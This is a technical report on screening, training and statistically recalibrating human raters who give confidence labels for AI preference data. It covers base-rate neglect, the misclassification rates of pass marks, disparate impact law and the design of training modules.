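This design separates neglect of the base rate from conservatism about the evidence. Suppose a rater answers 60% for the strong sign and 35% for the weak one when the base rate is 5%, and 85% and 60% when it is 30%. The higher base rate raises the rater's log odds by 1.33 for the strong sign and 1.02 for the weak one, an average of 1.18, but it should raise them by 2.10. The rater therefore gives the base rate 56% of its proper weight. Going from the weak sign to the strong one also raises the rater's log odds by an average of 1.18, but the correct increase is 1.39, so the rater gives the evidence 85% of its proper weight.

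Four answers are too few to estimate these weights precisely. If a rater's answers vary randomly by about 0.5 in log odds, the standard error of the base-rate weight is 0.24. That is enough to distinguish a rater who ignores base rates from one who uses them fully, but not a rater who gives them half the proper weight from one who gives them three quarters. The items also state the base rate, which the real task seldom does, so they test whether a rater can use a base rate but not whether the rater will notice one.

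A one- or two-sentence written explanation of how the rater reached an answer can show whether a wrong number came from poor reasoning or from misreading the question. It is also the only part of the battery where a record of pasted text is likely to reveal chatbot use, and the interviewer can ask about it in a video call.

The battery leaves out the CRT because its items are widely known and overlap with the choices between proportions. It omits the Berlin test because a general numeracy score doesn't show which error a rater makes. The vocabulary test was among the most informative per minute in Merkle and colleagues' study, but it doesn't test probability and would disadvantage people working in a second language. A team with another ten minutes could add the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which covers rules that the battery omits.

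Each applicant should get different numbers and claims from a large pool, so that a leaked copy is of little use. Before using the results to hire, the team can give the battery to about 100 current raters and compare their scores on each part with their performance on gold items. With 100 raters, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. That would be good evidence that a part predicts performance on gold items, but not enough to tell which part predicts it best.

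## Setting the pass mark and checking whom it excludes

Once raters have taken a test like this, the team can reject those who fail, or keep their preferences and ignore only their confidence labels. This choice matters more than the exact pass mark because it determines what the team loses each time a rater is misclassified.

### Rejecting raters or ignoring their confidence

Developers pay people to compare answers because they want a model that people find helpful. Someone who can't solve the citation problem can still tell which of two explanations was easier to follow. Many developers train only on the choice, so a rater whose confidence labels are useless may still be a good rater for them. Ignoring a rater's labels is also easier to undo than rejecting the rater, because if the test turns out to be poor, the team can go back to using the stored labels but can't recover judgments it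 never collected.

The case for rejecting a rater is strongest when their only task is to say how likely claims are to be true, because nothing useful remains once the team discards those probabilities. Rejection can also make sense when comparisons depend on probability, as in the citation example. A low puzzle score may also indicate carelessness that would spoil the rater's preferences too, but gold items check for carelessness more directly than puzzles do.

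A sensible default is to reject annotators who choose badly on gold items, and to ignore the confidence labels of those who choose well but reason poorly about probabilities. This default does not suit work that consists of likelihood judgments.

Ignoring a rater's confidence takes some care in soft-label training. If the team deletes the percentage and records a plain choice, the loss treats that choice as a label of 100%, the most confident label there is. For questions with a right answer, the team could give all such choices one moderate value instead. If these raters are right on 75% of comparable gold items, a label of 75% gives a target reward gap of 1.10. (Fitting a correction to each rater's own percentages may preserve more of the information in them.)

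### How often a pass mark is wrong

Suppose that test scores and true skill are jointly normal with correlation r, and that the team passes the top half of applicants. Call people skilled if they are in the top half for true skill. The share of applicants whom the test puts in the wrong half is

1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

If T is the test score and E is everything the test misses, true skill is r·T + √(1 − r²)·E, where T and E are independent and have the same spread. Plotting each applicant at (T, E) gives a round cloud, so the share of applicants in a wedge from the center depends only on the wedge's angle. One line through the center separates those who pass from those who fail, and another separates skilled people from the rest. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the misclassified applicants are in the two opposite wedges with that angle. These wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the full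 2π, so the misclassified share is arccos(r)/π, which is equivalent to the formula above.

With r = 0.5, the test puts 33% of applicants in the wrong half. With r = 0.67, roughly the correlation Merkle and colleagues found between test scores and forecasting accuracy, it misclassifies 27%. With r = 0.48, the estimate for a more uniform pool of professional raters, it misclassifies 34%. Even with r = 0.87, the figure for the one-hour forecasting test, it misclassifies 16%.

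Suppose 100 applicants, 50 of them skilled, take a test whose scores correlate with skill at r = 0.5. If 50 pass, 33 of them are skilled and 17 are not, and the team rejects the other 17 skilled applicants. Picking 50 applicants at random would yield about 25 skilled people, so the test adds about eight. The table shows the results for other pass marks at the same correlation.

| Pass mark | People rejected | Skilled people among them | Skilled share of those who pass |
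|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Reject the bottom 10% | 10 | 2 | 54% |
| Reject the bottom half | 50 | 17 | 67% |
| Reject the bottom 80% | 80 | 34 | 78% |

A low pass mark barely improves the average and catches only about three of the ten weakest raters, but it also turns away few people who would have done well. A higher pass mark does less harm if the team ignores only the confidence labels of people who fail, because the 17 skilled people who fail when it is set at the median still contribute their preferences.

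Whether better labels are worth the lost raters depends on what else the team could do with the money. Suppose half the applicants are skilled, and their confidence labels have a mean squared error of 1 in log odds, while everyone else's have 4. Without a test, the average is 2.5. If the team rejects the lower-scoring half and two-thirds of those who remain are skilled, the average falls by 20%, to 2.0. If the team instead keeps everyone and averages two raters' log odds on each item, the mean squared error falls to 1.25, provided the raters' errors are independent and unbiased. Averaging reduces the error much more, but it doubles the cost of labeling, while a test is paid for once per applicant. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, so screening looks better when raters tend to make the same mistake.

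### Smaller errors that may not cancel

Screening could also make the remaining errors more alike. A Lisbon experiment raises this possibility in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti, 2023). The researchers gave 80 students six problems modeled on Kahneman and Tversky's engineers-and-lawyers problem. The original has no exact answer because it doesn't specify how much better a description fits engineers than lawyers. The researchers therefore asked each participant what percentage of each group a description fits, then set the base rates so that two problems had a correct answer of 25%, two of 50% and two of 75%.

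For example, a participant might say that 90% of engineers and 30% of lawyers enjoy science fiction and writing code. The problem would then describe a group of 10 engineers and 90 lawyers. By the participant's own estimates, nine engineers and 27 lawyers fit the description, so someone who fits it has a 9/36, or 25%, chance of being an engineer.

The participants did fairly well, with median answers of 25%, 50% and 60%. They also answered six questions from versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. For each person, the researchers calculated the mean error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and the mean absolute error, which ignores the direction of each error. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last three rows show calculated results for imaginary participants who follow a simple strategy.

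| Participants | Mean error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 reflection questions correct | −0.7 | 22.7 |
| 2 to 4 correct | −3.0 | 20.3 |
| 5 or 6 correct | −11.9 | 17.2 |
| Imaginary: ignores the base rate | about +15 | about 22 |
| Imaginary: repeats the base rate and ignores the description | about −13 | about 13 |
| Imaginary: answers 50% every time | 0 | 17 |

The most reflective participants made smaller errors that tended in one direction, while the least reflective made larger errors that nearly canceled out. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that less reflective people's answers may therefore be more accurate when averaged over several problems.

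This is weak evidence against screening. The correlation between reflection and mean error was −0.25, and with 80 people its 95% confidence interval is about −0.45 to −0.04. More importantly, each person's errors canceled across six problems, whereas a labeling team averages several people's answers to the same item. As the last row of the table shows, someone who answers 50% every time has a mean error of zero and a smaller absolute error than the most reflective group, but tells the team nothing. Averaging the answers of a thousand such people would still give 50% for an item where the correct answer is 75%.

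The average answer to each kind of problem is closer to what a crowd of raters would produce. The averages were 33%, 47% and 56%, and the correct answers were 25%, 50% and 75%, so pooling the answers left an error of 0.86 in log odds on the last kind. The published tables don't break these averages down by reflection score, so we can't tell from them whether a screened crowd would do better or worse on a given item.

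Ferreira and colleagues interpret the reflective group's negative errors as a sign that its members gave base rates too little weight, but the results for the imaginary participants suggest the opposite. The average description on its own made the first group about 65% likely, so someone who ignored the base rates would answer about 65% every time and be too high on average. Someone who ignored the description would be about 13 points too low, which is close to the reflective group's result. These calculations use the average description and are approximate. But if reflective people rely too much on a stated base rate, a crowd selected for reflection could give warning signs too little weight and miss real flaws.

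The general concern is sound even if this experiment can't settle it. When n people judge the same item, the mean squared error of their average is

b² + s²/n,

where b is the error they share and s is the spread of their individual errors. Suppose, with invented figures in percentage points, that screened raters have b = 12 and s = 15, while unscreened raters have b = 1 and s = 28. A single screened rater is much better, with a mean squared error of 369 against 785. With three raters the screened group is still ahead, at 219 against 262. With four they are about equal, and with five the unscreened group wins, at 158 against 189. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected three to five grades for each pair, so a project of that kind could fall on either side.

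### Whose preferences go missing

Large surveys of adult numeracy generally find higher average scores among people with more education and lower scores among older adults. Men tend to score somewhat higher than women, and averages differ widely between countries. These gaps may be smaller or different in a pool of professional raters. A test made of word problems also measures reading ability in the test's language, which puts second-language speakers at a disadvantage that may be unrelated to how well they reason about probability.

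A modest difference in average scores can produce a large difference in pass rates. Suppose that group Y scores 0.3 standard deviations below group X on average, with the same spread. If half of X passes, 38% of Y passes. The gap matters more as the pass mark rises:

| Pass rate in group X | Pass rate in group Y | Y's rate as a share of X's |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 38% | 76% |
| 20% | 13% | 63% |

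If the groups apply in equal numbers and the pass mark is X's median, X makes up 57% of the raters who remain. That shift has little effect on most comparisons, but it can reverse a close one. Suppose 65% of X and 33% of Y prefer response A, and that within each group, those who pass have the same tastes as those who fail. Screening then raises the share of raters who prefer A from 49% to 51%.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a larger shift when they removed their most inconsistent raters. They didn't use a probability test, but their result shows that a team can change the values in a dataset while believing it is only removing noise.

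In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) explain that minority values can disappear from labels because majority voting removes disagreement or because too few people with those values label the data. They group judgments by the values behind them, using raters' written reasons, an expert list of values or raters' social and cultural backgrounds. For preference data, they also divide the reward gap by a separate learned number for each group, so that one group's choices can be more predictable than another's. This method could help with values that are present in the data, but it cannot restore the judgments of people whom a screening test excluded.

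Parappan and Henao also warn that background is only a proxy for values. A screened pool could match the applicants in age and sex but disagree with them about what makes a good answer. A team should therefore compare the two groups' preferences as well as count who passes.

### What US selection law asks of a test

Unequal pass rates are also a legal matter when the test is part of hiring. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped an employer from requiring a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test, because both requirements excluded disproportionately many Black people and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The employer's lack of discriminatory intent was no defense. Lawyers call this kind of exclusion disparate impact, and in 1991 Congress wrote the rule against it into Title VII, the main federal law against employment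 discrimination.

Under the four-fifths rule of thumb in the 1978 federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a pass rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the guidelines covered groups X and Y in the example above, a pass mark at X's median would put Y below that threshold, with a pass rate 76% of X's, but a pass mark that 90% of X passes would raise the ratio to 93%. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

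An employer whose test has an adverse impact must validate it under these guidelines. The most natural method here is criterion-related validation, showing with data that scores predict important parts of the work. A correlation with students' exam results or forecasting accuracy would be a weak substitute for a correlation with the quality of raters' own labels. The guidelines list 34 items of documentation as essential for this kind of study alone.

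The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, while acknowledging that they were still in effect. According to the opinion, aptitude tests are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

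Employers would still face some legal risk without the guidelines. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion doesn't amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute and could matter for a numeracy test. Title VII protects employees and job applicants, but many raters work as independent contractors or for a vendor, so a team needs legal advice on which rules apply to it, including in each of the other countries where it recruits.

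Even if an employer shows that a test is related to the job, people challenging it can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that challengers can win this way, but would require strong proof that the alternative works as well and costs no more. If a developer trains only on raters' choices, keeping low scorers and ignoring their confidence, instead of rejecting them, looks like such an alternative. This would be much harder to argue for a job that consists of likelihood judgments.

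### A pilot that excludes no one

The team should try the test on about 100 current raters before setting a pass mark. It should keep all of them, whatever their scores, and hide the scores from anyone who assigns or reviews their work. Over the following weeks, it should mix gold items into their ordinary tasks and ask for a confidence label on each. Everyone should get the same gold items, since a rater who happens to get easy ones will look more accurate.

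For each rater, the team then averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A lower average is better, so the team reverses its sign before correlating it with test scores. If the correlation is r and there are n raters, its standard error is roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1).

With r = 0.3 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.91/9.95, or about 0.09. If the true correlation is within the 95% confidence interval, 0.11 to 0.47, a pass mark at the median could misclassify 34% to 46% of raters. The team would need about 330 raters to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

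Keeping the low scorers is essential to the design. Suppose the true correlation between test scores and performance is 0.3 among all applicants, and the team employs only the top 50 of 100. Because their scores are closer together, the expected correlation among them falls to about 0.19, with a standard error of 0.14. The team could easily conclude that a useful test was worthless, and it would never learn how the rejected applicants would have performed.

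Too few gold items can hide a relationship in the same way, because luck then accounts for much of the difference between raters. The team can check this by splitting the items into two halves and correlating raters' accuracy on them. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h). Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates the correlation the team would find with a very large set of gold items. With h = 0.4, the reliability is 0.57, and an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.40. A pass mark at the median misclassifies 37% of raters when the correlation is 0.40, compared with 40% when it is 0.30. The correction also magnifies the uncertainty, so adding gold items is better than relying on a larger correction.

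The pilot can also show whom a pass mark would exclude. Raters can volunteer their age, sex, education, country and first language, and the team should store these answers apart from hiring records. A hundred raters will reveal only very large gaps in pass rates between groups. The team would need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 38%. Changes in preferences are easier to find, because every rater judges many pairs. The team can leave out the raters who would have failed, count how often the majority's choice changes, and compare that with the count after leaving out the same number of raters at random.

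Finally, the team can use the same gold items to test directly whether low scorers' errors cancel out when labels are averaged, which the Lisbon experiment could not do. It can average the confidence labels of all the raters, then of only those who would have passed, and see which average is closer to the truth with one, three and five raters per item. The team should choose the pass mark using half of the raters and check it on the other half, because the mark that looks best in one small sample will usually look worse in the next.

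## Training raters and wording the question

A rater who fails a test of probabilistic reasoning may not know the rule a question depends on, or may know it but not notice that it applies. Training can teach a missing rule. Rewording the question can make the rule easier to notice or leave the arithmetic to software. The new wording also reaches every rater at once. No published study appears to have tested either method on confidence labels for preference data, so the evidence comes from psychology experiments, studies of university students and research on forecasting.

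### Slowing down and knowing the rule

The simplest advice for raters is to take their time. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, tested this advice in an online experiment with 1,706 participants and 23,292 answers. Each participant worked on 12 problems covering six errors, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction error and denominator neglect. The researchers told some participants to give the first answer that came to mind and others to reflect deeply on each problem, while a control group worked at its own pace.

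At least a day earlier, everyone had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and answered two easy questions about each rule. In one easy question, people ranked three statements about Sally's car by how likely they were: it has Bluetooth speakers, it is green, and it has Bluetooth speakers and is green. Nothing about Sally makes the combination seem more likely than its parts, so someone who ranks it above either part probably doesn't know the conjunction rule.

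| Comparison | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Told to answer fast | 52.2% |
| Control group | 58.9% |
| Told to reflect | 61.6% |
| CRT score of 0, and of 3 | 42.0%, and 70.4% |
| Neither easy question on the matching rule correct, and both correct (control group) | 26.5%, and 68.5% |

People who were told to reflect took about a quarter longer but solved only 2.7 percentage points more of the problems, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for knowledge of the rules. A small bonus for accuracy helped about as little. Rushing had a larger effect, lowering the share of problems solved by 6.7 percentage points. Raters who are paid by the item already have a reason to rush, so easing that pressure may help more than reminding them to think carefully.

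People who knew the rule scored 42 points higher than people who didn't. Some of this difference reflects general ability, since people who knew the other rules also did better. But each correct answer about the matching rule was associated with 1.8 times the odds of solving a problem, compared with 1.2 times for a correct answer about another rule. Lawson and colleagues measured this knowledge but did not teach it, so a lesson might produce a smaller gain. Even people who answered both easy questions correctly missed almost a third of the harder problems.

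A team can use the same kind of easy question to find out why a rater failed. For example, it could ask which is more likely: that a date in an answer is correct, or that the date is correct and the answer has fewer than 200 words. A rater who gets this wrong needs to learn the rule, while one who gets it right but fails on realistic passages needs either practice in noticing when the rule applies or a more clearly worded question.

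Training raters in a procedure that looks careful is not enough if the procedure omits the relevant rule. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, studied 50 British intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned a standard method for comparing hypotheses. Analysts using this method score how far each piece of evidence conflicts with each hypothesis, but the method leaves out supporting evidence and does not require them to consider base rates. The analysts judged which of four tribes a detained person belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 features were in it. Those who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who had not learned it.

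### An hour of training for forecasters

The best evidence that short training can improve people's probability estimates on real questions comes from forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four yearly tournaments in which volunteers forecast political and economic events. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to a training course of less than an hour or to no training.

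The course taught people to start from a comparison class (a group of similar past cases) and ask how often the event happened in it. It also covered common errors in judging probability, how to average independent estimates, how to use statistical models, and how far to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives. In later years the researchers added pictures, short quizzes and some political science.

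Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Trained forecasters scored better than the control group by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years. They were ahead both at the start of each tournament and at the end, about nine months later.

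These percentages can understate the improvement, because even a perfect forecaster can't get a score of zero on uncertain events. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% has an expected score of 0.42, and someone who says 90% has an expected score of 0.50. A 10% improvement lowers 0.50 to 0.45, which is the expected score for saying about 82%, so the forecaster's error falls from 20 percentage points to 12.

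It is less clear which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate. But forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have done so on easier questions. In the first year, a separate course on imagining scenarios and challenging assumptions improved scores by 11%, about as much as the course on probability.

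Some of the benefit may also not apply to labeling. In two of the four years, trained forecasters made or tended to make more forecasts per question, which seemed to explain part of their advantage, but raters usually judge an item only once. The forecasters were also an unusual group, since about two thirds had some graduate education and the analysis included only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

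After the first year, Chang and colleagues found no sign that how much training helped depended on a person's ability. This is a reason to train all raters who give confidence labels, including those who pass the screening test.

### Teaching Bayes' rule with counts

One way to teach Bayes' rule is with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one group, such as "40 of the 50 answers with a fabricated citation". The format helps even without training. *When, Why, and For Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of twenty years of research on the format. According to *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025), the meta-analysis found that untrained people solve about 5% of problems stated in probabilities and about 25% of those stated in natural frequencies.

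That still leaves three quarters of the answers wrong. The format may also do least for the raters who need it most. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a study of 342 college students, found that the format mainly helped people who were already good with numbers.

Teaching people to make the conversion themselves works better. In 2001, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported that a computer tutorial could teach this in less than two hours, and that its effects lasted longer than those of training in the formula for Bayes' rule. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, found a similar pattern among 113 students. Those who learned the formula did as well at first as those who learned to use tables, grids or trees of counts, but solved fewer problems four weeks later.

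Steib and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments, with 515 law and medical students. Their courses took 32 minutes on average. One taught natural frequencies without a diagram, and another added a double tree, which divides the cases by whether they have the flaw and then regroups them by whether they show the sign. In the citation example, the tree works as follows:

1. Start with 1,000 answers.
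2. Divide them into 50 with a fabricated citation and 950 without.
3. Divide the 50 into 40 that show the warning sign and 10 that don't, and the 950 into 95 and 855.
4. Regroup them by the sign: 40 + 95 = 135 answers show it, and 10 + 855 = 865 don't.
5. Read off the answer, 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

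| Course | Before | Same day | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26% | 25% |
| Natural frequencies, no diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Natural frequencies with a double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |

The untrained group improved by about 10 points just from retaking the test. The course without a diagram had a 30-point advantage over that group on the day, but only 9 points after eight weeks. The double tree's advantage was 46 points on the day and 32 after eight weeks, and it was the only course that suited students equally well whatever their mathematics grades. But a course using another diagram, a square divided into areas, did no better than natural frequencies alone.

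The skill carried over to new stories. The test problems stated percentages and included no diagram, so students had to make the conversion themselves. They did about equally well on problems from the other profession, such as a question about prenatal screening given to law students.

Going from these problems to labeling is a much bigger step. Every problem stated a base rate and how often the sign appeared with and without the condition. Someone reading a model's answer sees none of these numbers and has to realize that they matter. But Steib and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was within half a percentage point, which is stricter than a soft label requires. A rater who says 35% in the citation example would fail but be off by only about 0.25 in log odds.

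### Changing the question

In natural frequencies, the citation question reads:

> Of 1,000 answers like this one, 50 contain a fabricated citation, and 40 of those 50 have an odd journal title. The other 950 contain no fabricated citation, and 95 of them have an odd journal title. Of all the answers with an odd journal title, how many contain a fabricated citation? ___ out of ___

This wording is useful in a lesson, but a team that knows all these numbers can calculate the 30% without a rater. In ordinary work, the team should ask raters for what it doesn't know. The table gives four ways to do this.

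| Change | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Show the base rate | "About 50 of every 1,000 answers like this one contain a fabricated citation. How likely is it that this one does?" |
| Ask for the two ingredients | "Of 1,000 answers like this one, how many contain a fabricated citation? How many times as common is a citation this suspicious in those answers as in the rest?" |
| Ask about other raters | "If 100 other raters compared these two responses, how many would choose A?" |
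| Split the response into claims | "How likely is the first claim to be true? If it is true, how likely is the second?" |

**Showing the base rate** is the easiest change, and it helps raters who don't know how common a flaw is. Raters may still underweight it, and one who gives it half its proper weight will say 65% in the citation example. The rate also has to match the type of item. If fabricated citations occur in 20% of medical answers but the team shows the overall rate of 5%, a rater who reasons perfectly will say 30% when the correct probability is 67%. The rate should come from a random sample of ordinary work, because a set of feedback items may contain far more flawed answers than usual.

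Asking raters separately for the base rate and the strength of the evidence prevents them from leaving out the base rate, because software combines the two estimates. If a rater says that 100 of 1,000 answers contain a fabricated citation, and that a citation this suspicious is six times as common in those answers as in the others, the odds are 100/900 × 6, or 0.67, which gives a probability of 40%. When the team already knows the base rate, it can ask only about the evidence. A rater who then says 16 times instead of the correct 8 is off by 0.69 in log odds, much less than the 2.94 from ignoring a 5% base rate.

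The method can overstate the probability of fabrication when an answer contains several related warning signs. Suppose the citation has an odd journal title and an odd volume number, and the two nearly always occur together. A rater who multiplies the odds of fabrication by eight for each sign will get a probability of 77%, but the second sign adds almost nothing, so the right answer is still about 30%. Raters should therefore judge the citation's overall appearance once instead of scoring each sign separately.

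Asking raters to predict how other raters will vote measures the expected share of votes rather than the rater's own confidence. This share is close to what the Bradley–Terry model requires, and a team can check the predictions against real votes without knowing which response is better. The question works poorly for factual claims, because a careful rater who knows that colleagues ignore base rates may correctly predict that 80 of 100 will call a citation fabricated, while believing that the probability it is fabricated is 30%.

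**Splitting a response into claims** addresses raters' tendency to average probabilities, because software multiplies their answers instead. The "if it is true" wording matters because claims often depend on each other. If three claims come from one source and are all true or all false, a rater who gives the first 90% should give the others 100%, and the product stays at 90%.

Small errors can still add up. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true but the rater gives each 90%, the estimate for the whole response falls from 60% to 35%. Experiments on a related task suggest that splitting a judgment into parts can cause such errors. Mandel and colleagues asked analysts for the probability that a detained person came from any hostile tribe and for the probability of each hostile tribe separately. The separate probabilities should have added up to the probability for the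 group, but their sum tended to be higher, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. Raters who consider ten separate ways an answer could be wrong may likewise overestimate the total risk.

For likelihood judgments, it is probably best to supply a reliable base rate, ask raters only about the evidence, and split up responses that contain many claims. This is an inference from laboratory research. A team can test it with little effort by randomly assigning raters to different wordings of the same gold items, then comparing the squared errors of the resulting probabilities and the time each wording takes.

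The interface can help too. *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* describes experiments in which people reasoned better when they could handle the information in a problem as a set of cards, even when the problem stated probabilities instead of counts. Moving cards would be too slow for every label, but it could be useful in training.

### How a current dataset collects likelihood judgments

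In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected judgments much like those a labeling team might want. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, has 210 items, each with a situation and a possible effect. In one item, raters read about a drought and judge how likely it is that the crops died as a result. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item.

Raters answered on a slider from 0 to 100, with a guide that matched words to numbers. For example, 51 to 65 meant "somewhat likely" and 85 to 94 meant "highly likely". The guide makes it less likely that two people who mean the same thing will choose very different numbers. Before starting, raters practiced on five simple items and got feedback if their answer fell outside the intended range. The researchers chose practice items on which most people would broadly agree.

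The design also included five attention checks, and the researchers excluded everyone who failed more than one. These checks catch people who aren't reading, but a careful reader who ignores base rates can pass all of them. The practice feedback teaches people how to use the scale but not how to combine a base rate with evidence.

Kamath and colleagues had 30 new people rate 30 of the items again to see whether the ratings were reproducible. The average ratings put the items in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. With another new group and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. The researchers also found no significant differences in the distribution of ratings for each item.

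This shows that another group of similar people would give similar answers, but not that the answers are correct. For example, repeating the Linda problem with new students would probably reproduce the conjunction error very reliably. ProbCOPA has no known correct probabilities to compare the answers with, and the researchers told raters that the main items had no right or wrong answers.

The correlation also describes averages over more than 25 people. Raters disagreed most about items in the middle of the scale, and they did not closely agree on a rating near 50% for any item. If individual ratings of an item vary by 20 points, the average of 28 ratings varies by about 4 points, while the average of three varies by about 12. A project with one to three raters per item is therefore unlikely to match ProbCOPA's reproducibility.

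Kamath and colleagues included only questions about effects in ProbCOPA because earlier research had found that people have trouble judging how likely a cause is. Labeling often requires that kind of judgment. For example, a rater who sees an odd journal title has to reason backward from it to whether the model invented the citation. ProbCOPA is therefore a good model for how to set up a scale and check consistency, but it provides little evidence about whether raters can handle the citation problem.

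### A 45-minute training module

The following module combines the methods with the best evidence: natural frequencies, a double tree, comparison classes and practice with feedback. Sedlmeier argues in *Improving Statistical Reasoning by Using the Right Representational Format* that people learn statistics by doing it, so the module spends more time on exercises than on explanation. Nobody has tested the module as a whole.

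| Order | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First test: four warning-sign problems and two passages, without feedback | 7 |
| 2 | Worked example: the citation problem as a double tree | 8 |
| 3 | Four warning-sign exercises with feedback | 10 |
| 4 | Two exercises on splitting passages into claims | 6 |
| 5 | Six real model answers with no numbers stated, with feedback | 7 |
| 6 | Second test with new numbers and passages | 7 |

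In part 3, raters draw a double tree for each problem before they answer. The feedback shows the completed tree, so they can see where they went wrong. The four exercises cover different situations:

| Flaw and base rate | Sign in flawed answers, and in the rest | What the rater sees | Correct answer | If the rater ignores the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation, 10% | 60%, and 20% | Sign present | 25% | 75% |
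| Code that fails a test, 40% | 50%, and 25% | Sign present | 57% | 67% |
| Dangerous medical advice, 2% | 90%, and 20% | Sign absent | 0.3% | 11% |
| Wrong date, 15% | 30%, and 30% | Sign present | 15% | 50% |

The last exercise teaches raters that a sign is useless if it is equally common in good and bad answers. The code exercise shows that ignoring the base rate does less harm when a flaw is common.

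Part 4 starts with a passage containing two independent claims, with probabilities of 80% and 70%. Raters estimate the probability that both are true and then see the answer, 56%. In the other exercise, the second claim follows from the first, so the probability that both are true equals the probability of the first.

Part 5 is meant to help raters notice when the rules apply. Before judging each model answer, they write down a comparison class, such as "medical answers with citations", and estimate how common the flaw is in that class. The feedback should state the true rate, because six examples are too few to show it. If the rate is 5%, there is a 74% chance that none of six randomly chosen answers has the flaw.

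To test whether the module works, the team should randomly assign half its raters to take it now and half later, and give both groups the two tests about 30 minutes apart. Without a control group, the team could mistake the effect of practice for learning, as it would have with Steib and colleagues' untrained students. Training only the raters who failed would be even more misleading, because some of them were just unlucky. If scores on two versions of the test correlate at 0.6, raters who average one standard deviation below the mean on the first will average only 0.6 standard deviations below it on the second, even without training.

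The second test shows only whether raters learned the exercises. The main measure should be the squared error of their confidence labels on gold items in ordinary work, about eight weeks later. If the benefit is as large as in the first year of the forecasting tournaments, the team needs about 75 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the benefit is only as large as in the third year, the team needs about 185 per group. If the trained raters do better on the second test but not on the gold items, the time would be better spent rewording the question.

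## Recalibrating and weighting labels instead of excluding raters

Some raters will still make errors after training, even when the question is well worded. If a rater's errors follow a regular pattern, the team can keep the rater and correct the stated probabilities. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the one that the rater's record on gold items supports. Weighting keeps the stated probability but changes how much it counts when the team combines labels from several raters. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from medical images, general-knowledge questions and AI judges. No published study appears to have tested them on human confidence labels for preference data.

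### A straight line in log odds

The usual way to recalibrate is with a function that is a straight line in log odds. If logit(p) stands for the log odds of p, the corrected probability f(p) follows from

logit f(p) = α logit(p) + β.

The slope α stretches or shrinks a rater's confidence. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%, which suits a rater who is overconfident in both directions. The shift β moves every label up or down by the same amount in log odds.

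To find α and β, the team needs gold items on which the rater has stated a probability. It first has to cap labels of 0% and 100%, as with soft labels. It then runs a logistic regression, a standard procedure for finding the α and β that make the known answers most probable.

If the base rate never changes, this function can completely undo base-rate neglect. In the citation example, ignoring the base rate makes every label 2.94 too high in log odds, so the right values are α = 1 and β = −2.94. This correction turns 89% back into 30% and 18% into 1.2% without the rater having to learn Bayes' rule.

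Milder errors are just as easy to repair. Suppose a rater gives the evidence a fraction w of its proper weight and the base rate a fraction v, and the base rate has log odds of b. The exact correction is then

α = 1/w and β = b(1 − v/w).

If a rater gives the evidence 85% of its proper weight and the base rate 56% of its proper weight, recalibrating their log odds requires a slope of α = 1.18 and, when the base rate is 5%, an intercept of β = −1.00.

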